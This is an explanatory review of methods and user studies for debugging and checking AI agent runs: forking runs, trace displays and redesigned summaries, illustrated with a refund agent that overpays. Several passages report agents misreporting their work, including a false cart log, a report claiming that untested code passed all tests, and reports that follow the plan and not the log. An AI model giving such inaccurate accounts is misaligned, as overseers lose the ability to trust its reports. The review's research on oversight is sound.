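| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

On the harder Magentic-One tasks, most tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one run, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive. Developers can therefore use inconclusive results to find out what their agents lack.

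A result can be refuted even when DoVer picked the right step, because the replacement it wrote may have been poor. In a question about train passengers, however, the diagnosis was clearly wrong. DoVer's hypothesis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, so it told the agent to open the file. The agent had already done so, and the new attempt failed too.

Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticised the final answer and the system then revised it. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, which suggests that going back into the run was important. However, the model that wrote the edits had the correct answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to reveal it, whereas a developer often won't know the answer. Ma and colleagues also report no unedited forks, so some of the repaired runs might have succeeded on a second try anyway.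 The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and current ones may follow edits more reliably.

### Comparing edited and unedited forks

One successful fork may be luck. Suppose the developer adds "Refund only damaged items" to the agent's instructions and forks the refund run just before span 9, where the model sets the amount. If the fork now produces a request for $40, it might have done so without the new sentence. To check, she needs to compare it with unedited forks from the same checkpoint.

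Changing 65 to 40 by hand, as in the first example, tests only whether the later steps work with the right amount. It would not answer this question, because the model no longer sets the amount.

Suppose she makes ten forks of each kind:

| | Requests $40 | Requests another amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4 | 6 |
| Edited | 9 | 1 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this unlikely would occur if the edit made no difference. It takes the 13 correct results as fixed and counts the ways to distribute them among the 20 forks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

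```
All distributions             C(20,13)            =  77,520
4 unedited, 9 edited          C(10,4) × C(10,9)   =   2,100
3 unedited, 10 edited         C(10,3) × C(10,10)  =     120
The same splits reversed                          =   2,220

p  =  (2,100 + 120 + 2,220) / 77,520  =  about 0.057
```

This p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result only suggests that the edit helped. With the same success rates in 20 forks of each kind, p would be about 0.002.

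The success rate without an edit also affects how to read DoVer's results. If unedited forks succeeded 40% of the time, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three rule in about 35% of cases. *ReplayRCA* cites a dataset in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures, and at that rate a useless edit would pass in about 1.4% of cases. Nobody knows the rate for DoVer's runs, so it is hard to say how many of its repairs came from the edits.

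*ReplayRCA* builds this comparison into its score. A model reads a failed run from the simulated back office of an online shop, where the tasks include refunds, and proposes one replacement action. The software then compares five forks that begin with the replacement and five that begin with the agent's original action:

```
repair score  =  success rate with the replacement
                 − success rate with the original action
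```

A fork can succeed without any edit, even after a failure that looked systematic. The researchers started the benchmark with 78 failures on tasks where the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They discarded 16 because at least two of five unedited forks succeeded. On the remaining 62, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, so some single changes do repair runs. When the researchers forced a strong model to change the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, which is consistent with AGDebugger's users having more success with early edits.

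The developer should also compare the unedited forks with the original continuation, because forks can agree with one another but not with the original run, as happened in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that several methods, including DoVer and *Causal Agent Replay*, run forks, but that none reports a measured rate of agreement with the original.

Even a well-controlled fork shows only that the edit changes the outcome from that checkpoint, not that the original text caused the failure. The new sentence about damaged items might prevent the wrong refund, but so might a tool that accepts only item numbers. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same run.

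An edit's location can matter as well as its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the developer tests her new sentence as a user message, she can't assume it will work equally well in the agent's standing instructions.

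### The cost of forking

A fork needs fewer model calls than a full rerun because it skips the earlier steps. Twenty complete refund runs would need 140 model calls, including the sub-agent's, while twenty forks from just before span 9 would need 60. If the developer only wants to know which amount the model requests, she can stop each fork after its first model call. That would take 20 calls, and no fork would reach the payment tool.

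Short forks are also easier to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that a full rerun is costly and that its later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. But a short fork can't show how the change affects what happens after the fork ends, such as whether the agent tells the customer the right amount.

The cost rises quickly for longer runs. In the three Magentic-One sets, DoVer made about 8 to 12 live continuations per failed run that it edited, all of them with edits. Even a late fork may use many input tokens, because its prompts include the earlier history. A developer would probably reserve careful comparisons for faults that affect many runs.

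### Could an end user fork a run?

VibeTrace, the viewer by Yan and colleagues, has a simple form of forking called Redirect, which keeps the old branch in grey beside the new one. In one case, an agent building a web application for meal suggestions chose its visual style without asking the user. He forked the run just before building began, keeping the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent then asked about his preferences, and the new version suited him better. This is a single example with an experienced user, and Yan and colleagues did not test Redirect separately in a controlled study.

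End users don't have to find out why the first branch went wrong, so they may need fewer forks than developers. One good branch is enough if they can check the result. This could work well for a task that produces a document, such as a holiday budget. The user could fork the run before the calculations and ask for a cheaper hotel without repeating the search for flights.

For the refund, the employee would need the fork before the agent issues the payment. The shop could pause the agent at that point and show him two simulated outcomes, a $65 refund for the whole order and a $40 refund for the damaged item. He could choose between them without knowing anything about models, but someone at the shop would have to build the simulation and decide which alternatives to offer.

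A user who had to write the edits without help would probably have more trouble than AGDebugger's participants, who knew the correct answer and had a list of the errors. The user might also mistake chance for the effect of the change. If the user asked for a cheaper hotel and the new budget also had a cheaper flight, the agent might have chosen a different flight by chance on the second run.

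## How well end users catch errors with a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on how well end users notice errors in a run. It describes three user studies of Magentic-UI, a research tool with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The tool's trace contains the agent's plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser.

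Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total.

### Errors missed in the ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might on a working day. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked the results that each person and the agent had reached together:

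| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, but include errors that participants noticed. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

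In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed a log entry that listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The entry was false, so a clearer layout would not have helped. The refund run would have the same problem if `issue_refund` returned "ok" without paying.

Most of the wrong recipe lists were wrong because the agent didn't scroll down to a section of appetizers whose heading was already visible. A trace lists the steps an agent took, so it has no entry for a step the agent missed.

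Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer, and some looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. A user who did this would miss the wrong refund, because "I refunded the damaged item" sounds plausible.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. For the refund run, they might look like this:

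```
Flowchart
  look up order --> check policy --> issue refund --> send email

Text with citations (underlined words open the evidence)
  The agent looked up _order 1042_, _issued a refund_
  and _emailed the customer_.

Requirements and assumptions
  [x] Refund the damaged item
  [x] Email the customer
  Assumption: the refund covers the whole order
```

Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task. They had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also reply that there was too little information to tell. The full trace was available beside each summary. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

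| Summary | Correct judgements, answer wrong | Correct judgements, answer right | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

Participants did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, but the list may not be the reason. Each summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants also spent over two minutes longer per task with the list than with the other summaries, and they consulted the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

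On average, participants liked the full trace least. But eight of them also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking, and this group ranked the full trace first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another said they believed the answer because the steps seemed logical.

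Seeing the agent's process can help users catch some errors. In one task, the agent had to find reviews by people with children. A participant saw that no step checked whether the reviewer had a child, and correctly rejected the answer. But a flowchart is much less useful when the agent takes the right kind of step and gets a detail wrong, because a box labeled "issue refund" looks the same whether the refund is $40 or $65.

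A reasonable process is weak evidence if most wrong runs have one too. As an illustration, suppose that 80% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right after someone sees a reasonable process is:

```
        0.80 × 0.95
─────────────────────────────  =  about 82%
0.80 × 0.95  +  0.20 × 0.85
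```

Reading the flowchart should therefore raise the employee's confidence by only two percentage points. He would learn far more by comparing the amount paid with the price of the damaged item, because the two would match in a correct refund and differ in this one.

Participants also trusted wrong answers because the display contained evidence. One wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence rather than judging each one by its content. If people treat traces the same way, a detailed trace could make an agent seem more reliable even to someone who hardly reads it.

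Omissions seem to be especially hard to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often people missed an error in a model's written reasoning and still reported high trust in the model or high agreement with it. This happened in 35% to 42% of cases when the reasoning left something out, but in only 9% to 14% when it contained a contradiction or an invented claim. To catch an omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. The refund agent's closing sentence, which leaves out the amount, has this kind of error.

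The agent's own account can also make the process look tidier than it was. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares the plan, the log and the final report in 2,327 coding sessions. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. In some reports, the agent also claimed results that the log didn't support. In one, it said that all tests had passed, although it had run none. Someone who judges the process from such a report may be judging what the agent planned to do.

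### The redesigned trace

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item opened the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

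They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the redesigned trace and 73% with the ordinary one, or 37 and 35 out of 48. The averages published for each subgroup reveal where this small gain came from:

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The redesign therefore didn't help participants catch any more errors. They only stopped rejecting two answers that were right.

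The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. It also includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants missed 11 errors with each display. Their average confidence in those judgements was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the redesigned one:

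```
Difference in averages      4.82 − 3.64             =  1.18
Pooled standard deviation                              1.34
Uncorrected effect          1.18 / 1.34             =  0.88
Correction                  1 − 3 / (4 × 20 − 1)    =  0.962
Hedges' g                   0.88 × 0.962            =  0.85
```

The 20 in the correction is the number of judgements, 22, minus two. These are the main results, with their 95% confidence intervals:

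| Measure | Ordinary | Redesigned | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 | Yes |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 | Yes |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 | Yes |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 | No |

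The study's conclusion that people found errors faster with the redesign is only suggestive, because the interval for that result includes zero, which means the data are compatible with no difference. The accuracy result is also uncertain. Its interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't establish that the redesign makes no difference to accuracy.

The increase in misplaced confidence has the best statistical support, but its interval only just excludes zero. It is one of nine reported intervals, and if the redesign had no effect on anything and the nine results were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one excluded zero. The calculation for this subgroup also ignores that several judgements came from the same person.

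With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer were much more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so they could have used low confidence as a reason to check again. With the redesigned trace, average confidence was about the same whether the accepted answer was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82). If this effect is real, it could matter more than the small gain in accuracy.

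The green ticks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. They had based the ticks on the agent's account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In the refund run, "Refund the damaged item" might receive a tick because of the agent's closing sentence, and the employee would then see a tick beside the requirement the agent had failed to meet.

### The limits of the three studies

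Twelve people are far too few to measure a small effect. A study with two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. A study in which everyone used both displays, like the third study, would need fewer people, but still many more than twelve.

The results may overstate how well ordinary end users would do, because the participants worked in technology and were already familiar with agents. The researchers also wrote the summaries and placed the highlights by hand. In a real product, a model would have to do this, and it could miss an important assumption or highlight the wrong evidence.

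Participants could use a web browser without restriction, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have raised accuracy with both displays and hidden a difference between them. End users can't always check a result this way, since repeating some tasks, such as issuing a refund, wouldn't be safe.

The studies didn't include a group that worked without a trace, so they can be used to compare traces but not to measure how much a trace helps people catch errors. People who had only the request, the answer and a browser might also have caught about half the errors.

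Participants were also there to judge answers, so they had more reason to look for errors than people usually do at work. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or stopped reading the reasoning agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely turned a person from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". People whose main job isn't software would probably have even less patience with a trace.

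### Other tests

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a different redesign on 14 university participants, eight of whom did not use agents. It also found that participants checked faster but were not significantly more accurate.

The closest thing to a contrary result comes from a study of spreadsheets. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, present PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It displays the formula and the cells involved, and the user can correct that step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one task with PISTA and another with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them:

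| | PISTA | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Parts of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants gave fuller explanations with PISTA (p = 0.015), so they clearly understood more. The evidence that they caught more errors is weaker, because Sabouri and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of issues found, and their count includes issues the software itself detected. Participants completed about the same share of the task with either agent.

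Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while the agent works, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the agent they compared with PISTA provided only a summary. A list of that agent's steps and formulas, available at the end, might have helped just as much. Taking part can also make people less careful, as with one participant who trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

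If the refund agent paused before `issue_refund`, the employee could stop the payment, but only if he noticed that 65 was too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that produce no warning, like the wrong refund. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

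They corrected 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners corrected 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how agents work. The shop's employee understands refunds, so he may have an advantage over the participants in some of these studies.

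Participants also did better after learning of earlier mistakes. They corrected 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Some of this gain may have come from practice. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups were small, but the difference suggests that people soon stop being careful once an agent seems to be working again. The employee may not learn about a wrong refund for weeks, if at all.

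Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people check finished code rather than traces. Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some may have missed defects because they didn't look closely, and others because they didn't understand what they saw. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a way to separate these causes. The researchers gave business users encouragement and an incentive to distrust an AI's data analysis, then examined whether they could detect its flaws. A similar study of traces could show whether end users need more motivation to check or a display that is easier to understand.

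### Why developers' results differ

By contrast, better displays helped developers. Yan and colleagues, for example, found that developers answered questions faster and more accurately with VibeTrace. The difference is more likely due to the questions participants had to answer than to unfamiliarity with agents, since the Magentic-UI participants had also used agents.

VibeTrace's participants answered specific questions about a run, whereas users of Magentic-UI had to decide whether the result was right. The refund run shows why this is harder:

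| Question | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|
| How much did the agent refund? | Find span 10 and read the amount |
| Which step set the wrong amount? | Start from the 65 in span 10 and trace it back to span 9 |
| Is the refund right? | Think of comparing the amount with the price of the damaged item, find both values and compare them |

A better display can help end users find a span much faster when the question already points to it, but it may not help them work out which spans are relevant.

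A trace is also more likely to contain the answer to a developer's question than to an end user's. In the third Magentic-UI study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said it was possible to check certain facts, but not whether the agent's search was complete. To judge that, a user may need to know about sources the agent never opened.

Sometimes the right answer depends on the user's preferences. Three participants in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day and wanted different calculations, based on average, highest or weekend prices. One of the three also noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". A developer can find the step where the agent lost the sixth recipe without deciding whether the omission matters.

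None of these studies asked the same people both kinds of question about the same traces. The better display might have helped the VibeTrace participants much less if they had been asked whether each result was acceptable, with no hint that it contained an error.

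## Traces redesigned for end users

To reject the wrong refund, the employee needs to see the $40 price and the $65 payment together. A page designed for him might need only these lines:

```
You asked for     a refund for the damaged item in order 1042
                  and an email to the customer

Refund
  Damaged item    $40    order record (span 3)
  Amount paid     $65    payment (span 10)
  Difference      $25    equals the price of the undamaged item

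Email
  Sent            1      email (span 12)

Assumption        the refund covers both items
Not checked       whether the customer has received the money

Changes outside the agent
  Payment of $65 from the shop's account
  Email to the customer
```

The page follows the order of his request instead of the order of the steps. It puts the price next to the payment, though seven lines separate them in the tree, and links each amount to the span it came from.

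The last two lines list what the run changed. Only two of its four tools, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, changed anything; the others only read data. A span doesn't indicate whether a tool makes changes, so the shop's developers would have to label each one. The list is useful because it doesn't depend on the request. If the agent had also refunded a different order by mistake, that refund would match none of the employee's requirements but would still appear here.

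Agents often make assumptions without stating them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes how Magentic-UI worked out a family's ticket prices at two Seattle attractions. The children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent assumed that the family lived in Washington State. The aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed the second assumption. In the refund example, software could infer the assumption because 65 is the sum of the two prices.

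"Not checked" and "wrong" also need different marks. The $65 contradicts the request, but whether the money arrived is unknown. One participant ranked the list of requirements and assumptions first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other summaries sounded more confident than the evidence justified.

Most of these ideas come from the redesigned Magentic-UI trace, which did not help participants catch more errors. One important difference is that the refund page shows the amounts where that design showed a tick. Each of the studies below tests only part of such a page.

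### HANSEL

HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, links a web agent's answer to the pages it is based on. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a listings site. The agent sets the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park. An ordinary link might open the site without these settings, and the user would have to repeat the search to find the mistake.

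Zhang and colleagues first labelled 96 recorded runs and found that users needed only 25% of the steps and 42% of the page visits to trace or check the answer. The rest were mostly homepages, abandoned searches and failed actions.

HANSEL selects and restores the useful pages in four stages:

1. It converts the agent's log into a list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
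2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. A language model reads the request, the answer and the list. It picks the visits that the answer relied on and copies the exact text or setting that matters, such as a search query.
4. HANSEL opens these pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, and highlights the copied text in red.

The user can then change Highland Park to Detroit on the restored page and keep the other settings.

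The model picked 227 of the 497 page visits. According to the published rates, 182 of these were among the 211 that people had labelled as evidence, so the model missed 29 and added 45 that weren't needed. Of the 532 pieces of text it selected for highlighting, 446 were valid. Some of the others came from written reasoning and did not appear on the page.

HANSEL repeats the agent's actions on the live website, so it restores a page's settings but not its old contents. If the rent has changed since the run, the user sees the new rent. Repeating clicks is also only safe for actions like searching. For a click that confirms a refund, a saved copy of the page would be safer.

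In the user study, 14 people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a page that showed the answer and its source links. Both also provided the list of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task and had to submit the correct answer, so they needed to fix wrong answers as well as notice them.

| | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
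| Correct submissions, agent right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct submissions, agent wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Mean time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort for correct submissions (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and effort, but the difference in accuracy was four answers out of 56 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Participants finished 23 of 46 correct checks without leaving the page when they used HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 when they had links alone. With links alone, many repeated the agent's search in their own browser.

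It is harder to tell whether the rise in confidence was justified, because Zhang and colleagues do not report confidence separately for wrong submissions. They observed that some participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions. A researcher was also present throughout, which probably made people check more carefully than they would at home.

HANSEL can also make missing evidence obvious. One agent, asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum, answered from the model's own knowledge. HANSEL would have no web page to show as evidence for that answer, which should make a user suspicious.

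### Displaying a run as a workflow

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph that the user can edit and run again. It first matches the recorded tool calls to known types of step. A language model then reconstructs how data passed between steps, and a final check rejects connections to steps that don't exist. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs.

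Twenty regular users of agents judged whether recorded tasks had succeeded, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only a chat page. The chat page showed the prompt, the final result and a checklist of completed steps. The agent made the mistake in two of the four tasks. In the other two, the mistake was in the prompt, which participants could compare with a description of the job.

| Error | Chat page only | With the graph |
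|---|---|---|
| Agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt left out the separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent saved old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

This is better evidence than HANSEL's that a display can help people reject bad work, and the overall difference is statistically significant. But every task contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 23 out of 23. The study can't show whether the graph also leads people to reject correct work. It also doesn't compare the graph with an ordinary trace, which the chat page did not include.

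The graph helped most when an error changed the graph's shape, such as when the branch for the non-fiction books was missing and participants could see that. The refund run has no such gap, because the agent called the right tools in a sensible order. It is more like the customer review task, in which the agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones. Four of the six participants overlooked the missing connection between those steps in the graph. The employee could just as easily overlook that no arrow leads from the $40 price to the payment.

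How participants checked the agent's work seemed to matter as much as what they were shown. Those who looked only at the agent's output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed that the agent had done the job. Participants who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so part of the difference may be that more careful people compared sources. The refund needs the same kind of comparison, because $65 looks wrong only next to $40. A page that shows the two amounts together saves the employee from having to find and match them.

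*AgentGUI* (2026) presents another redesigned viewer, for long research tasks. Eight people used it to answer questions about recorded runs in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds in a standard dashboard. As in the VibeTrace study, participants knew from the questions what to look for, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would notice an error unprompted.

### Mistakes in the added layer

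Somebody or something has to turn a trace into requirements, assumptions and evidence. In a product, this would usually be a language model, and its mistakes would look like findings. Like the ticks in the Magentic-UI study, an entry might rest on the agent's own account:

```
[x] Refund the damaged item     Evidence: "I refunded the damaged item."
```

The employee would be worse off with the check mark than with the closing sentence alone, because the mark suggests that something has verified that sentence. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies objected that a check mark looked "100% confident" and left no room for doubt.

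*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* provides a measurement of how lenient such a checker can be. The researchers had a model decide whether the logs of coding sessions supported claims in the agents' reports. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand:

| | Log supports the claim | Log does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted the claim | 29 | 37 |
| Model rejected the claim | 7 | 26 |

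A viewer that placed a tick beside every claim the model accepted would have been wrong on 37 of 66 ticks. All 66 claims were ones that simple matching rules could not settle, so the error rate across all claims would probably be lower. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small, and a stronger one might do better. The researchers dropped Haiku's verdicts from their main analysis.

A summary based on the agent's own report also has little information to draw on. The median session had 59 actions, but the median report made four claims. A model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the session.

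About a third of the claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, which a log of actions often can't confirm. One agent reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log showed only file reads, edits and commands for inspecting the changes. Other reports gave numbers that nobody could check, such as 39 modified files when the log showed a handful of edits. The study recommends linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. In the refund run, span 10 records the payment, but no later step checks with the payment provider whether it went through, so "Refunded" should be marked as unverified.

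### Entries computed from the record

Ordinary code can produce most of the refund page without a model's judgement:

```
paid   =  amount in the arguments of issue_refund             65
price  =  price of the damaged item in get_order's result     40

Show both amounts. If they differ, show the difference.
```

This code doesn't use the closing sentence as evidence, but it still depends on how the request is interpreted. If the employee had asked for a refund of the whole order, $65 would be right and the code would raise a false alarm. Showing both amounts every time is therefore better than replacing them with a tick when the check passes, because the employee can still correct the mistake himself if the rule is wrong.

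*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) combines both kinds of entry but keeps them separate. Fixed code converts the transcript of a coding agent's session into records and lists any rows it does not recognise. A model then groups the records into steps and phases, and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by". Kim and colleagues warn that these groupings and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". Their viewer lets the reader open the records under every link and inspect how the model built the graph, so the reader can tell the agent's mistakes from the tracer's.

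In one of Kim and colleagues' two examples, an agent added a function to a software library. After the tests passed, the agent noticed a case it had not handled, repaired the function and ran a second test. Its closing status mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed both runs and which behaviour each had covered. The examples are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues did not test LEDGER with users.

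*Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes a stricter link, in which each claim comes with a quotation, its position in a recorded span and a hash of the text. Software can then confirm that the quotation is in the record, which would catch invented evidence like some of HANSEL's highlights. This check would not show that the quotation proves the claim, since a valid receipt for "I refunded the damaged item" could quote the "ok" from span 10.

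*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes labels for claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support. In its example, an agent reports that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. A reviewer could search for all contradicted claims without reading the rest of the trace.

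This works well when the agent states a number. The refund agent's closing sentence gives no amount, so a checker that starts from the agent's claims would have no figure to contradict and could pass it. The missing amount matters less on the refund page because the page starts from the request.

### What replay offers

For an end user, replay could take several forms, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees:

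| What the user could do | In the refund run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the decisive moment | See the order, then the payment | Participants suggested an animated view |
| Reopen a source | See the order page with $40 highlighted | HANSEL tested this as part of its interface |
| Run one step again | Look up the order again | Trace2Flow offered this, without a separate test |
| Try another assumption | See the amount for the damaged item only | Trace2Flow tested something similar on new tasks |

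Replaying a decisive moment would be most useful for work that happens on a screen. In the Magentic-UI pizza order, for example, a short recording of the cart could have shown that the log entry was false. Two participants in the second Magentic-UI study suggested an animated view of the agent's browser, but the redesigned trace did not include one. A person or a model would have to choose which moment to replay. For the refund, showing the two amounts side by side would probably work as well as any recording.

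Users can misjudge an agent's result even after watching its run. In the Trace2Flow study, every participant saw a reproduction of the agent's progress before judging the result, and those who had only the chat page were wrong in 16 of 23 sessions.

Rerunning a step gives the user new evidence to compare with the agent's result. Some Trace2Flow participants did this, but Wu and colleagues counted it together with other kinds of comparison, so the effect of rerunning alone is unknown. The employee could safely repeat `get_order`, but not `issue_refund`.

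Several Magentic-UI participants wanted to change the agent's course afterwards. Four asked to return to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there, and three wanted to edit a requirement or an assumption and have the agent act on the change. The studies did not test such a feature.

The closest test is the second half of the Trace2Flow study, in which participants had to adapt a finished task, for example by assessing the same job candidates for a different role. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions by editing and rerunning the graph, and in 13 of 23 by writing a new prompt with the old one available. The difference was not significant, and using the graph took slightly longer on average. Five participants, none with recent experience of workflow tools, said that learning to edit the graph took effort. An end user who wants to try another assumption may therefore find it easier to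 describe the change in words, provided the agent can try the change without paying anyone.

### What consumer agents show

Consumer products mostly show progress, links and screenshots. Wu and colleagues describe Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, as displaying the progress of a task and the agent's current activity. They modelled their chat page on it. After the refund run, a checklist in that style might look like this:

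```
[x] Look up order 1042
[x] Check the refund policy
[x] Issue the refund
[x] Email the customer
```

All four ticks would be accurate, but none would show the amount. The copy may differ from the real product, but the poor results with the chat page suggest that a list of completed steps is a weak basis for accepting work.

Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini, Google's assistant, links to related web pages in its answer or in a side panel. They also cite Operator, a browser agent OpenAI introduced in 2025, which showed screenshots of the pages it had visited. Links and screenshots can support an answer the agent found on a public website. But the shop keeps its prices and payment records in its own systems, so the employee would need links to the order and the payment record, and permission to open both.
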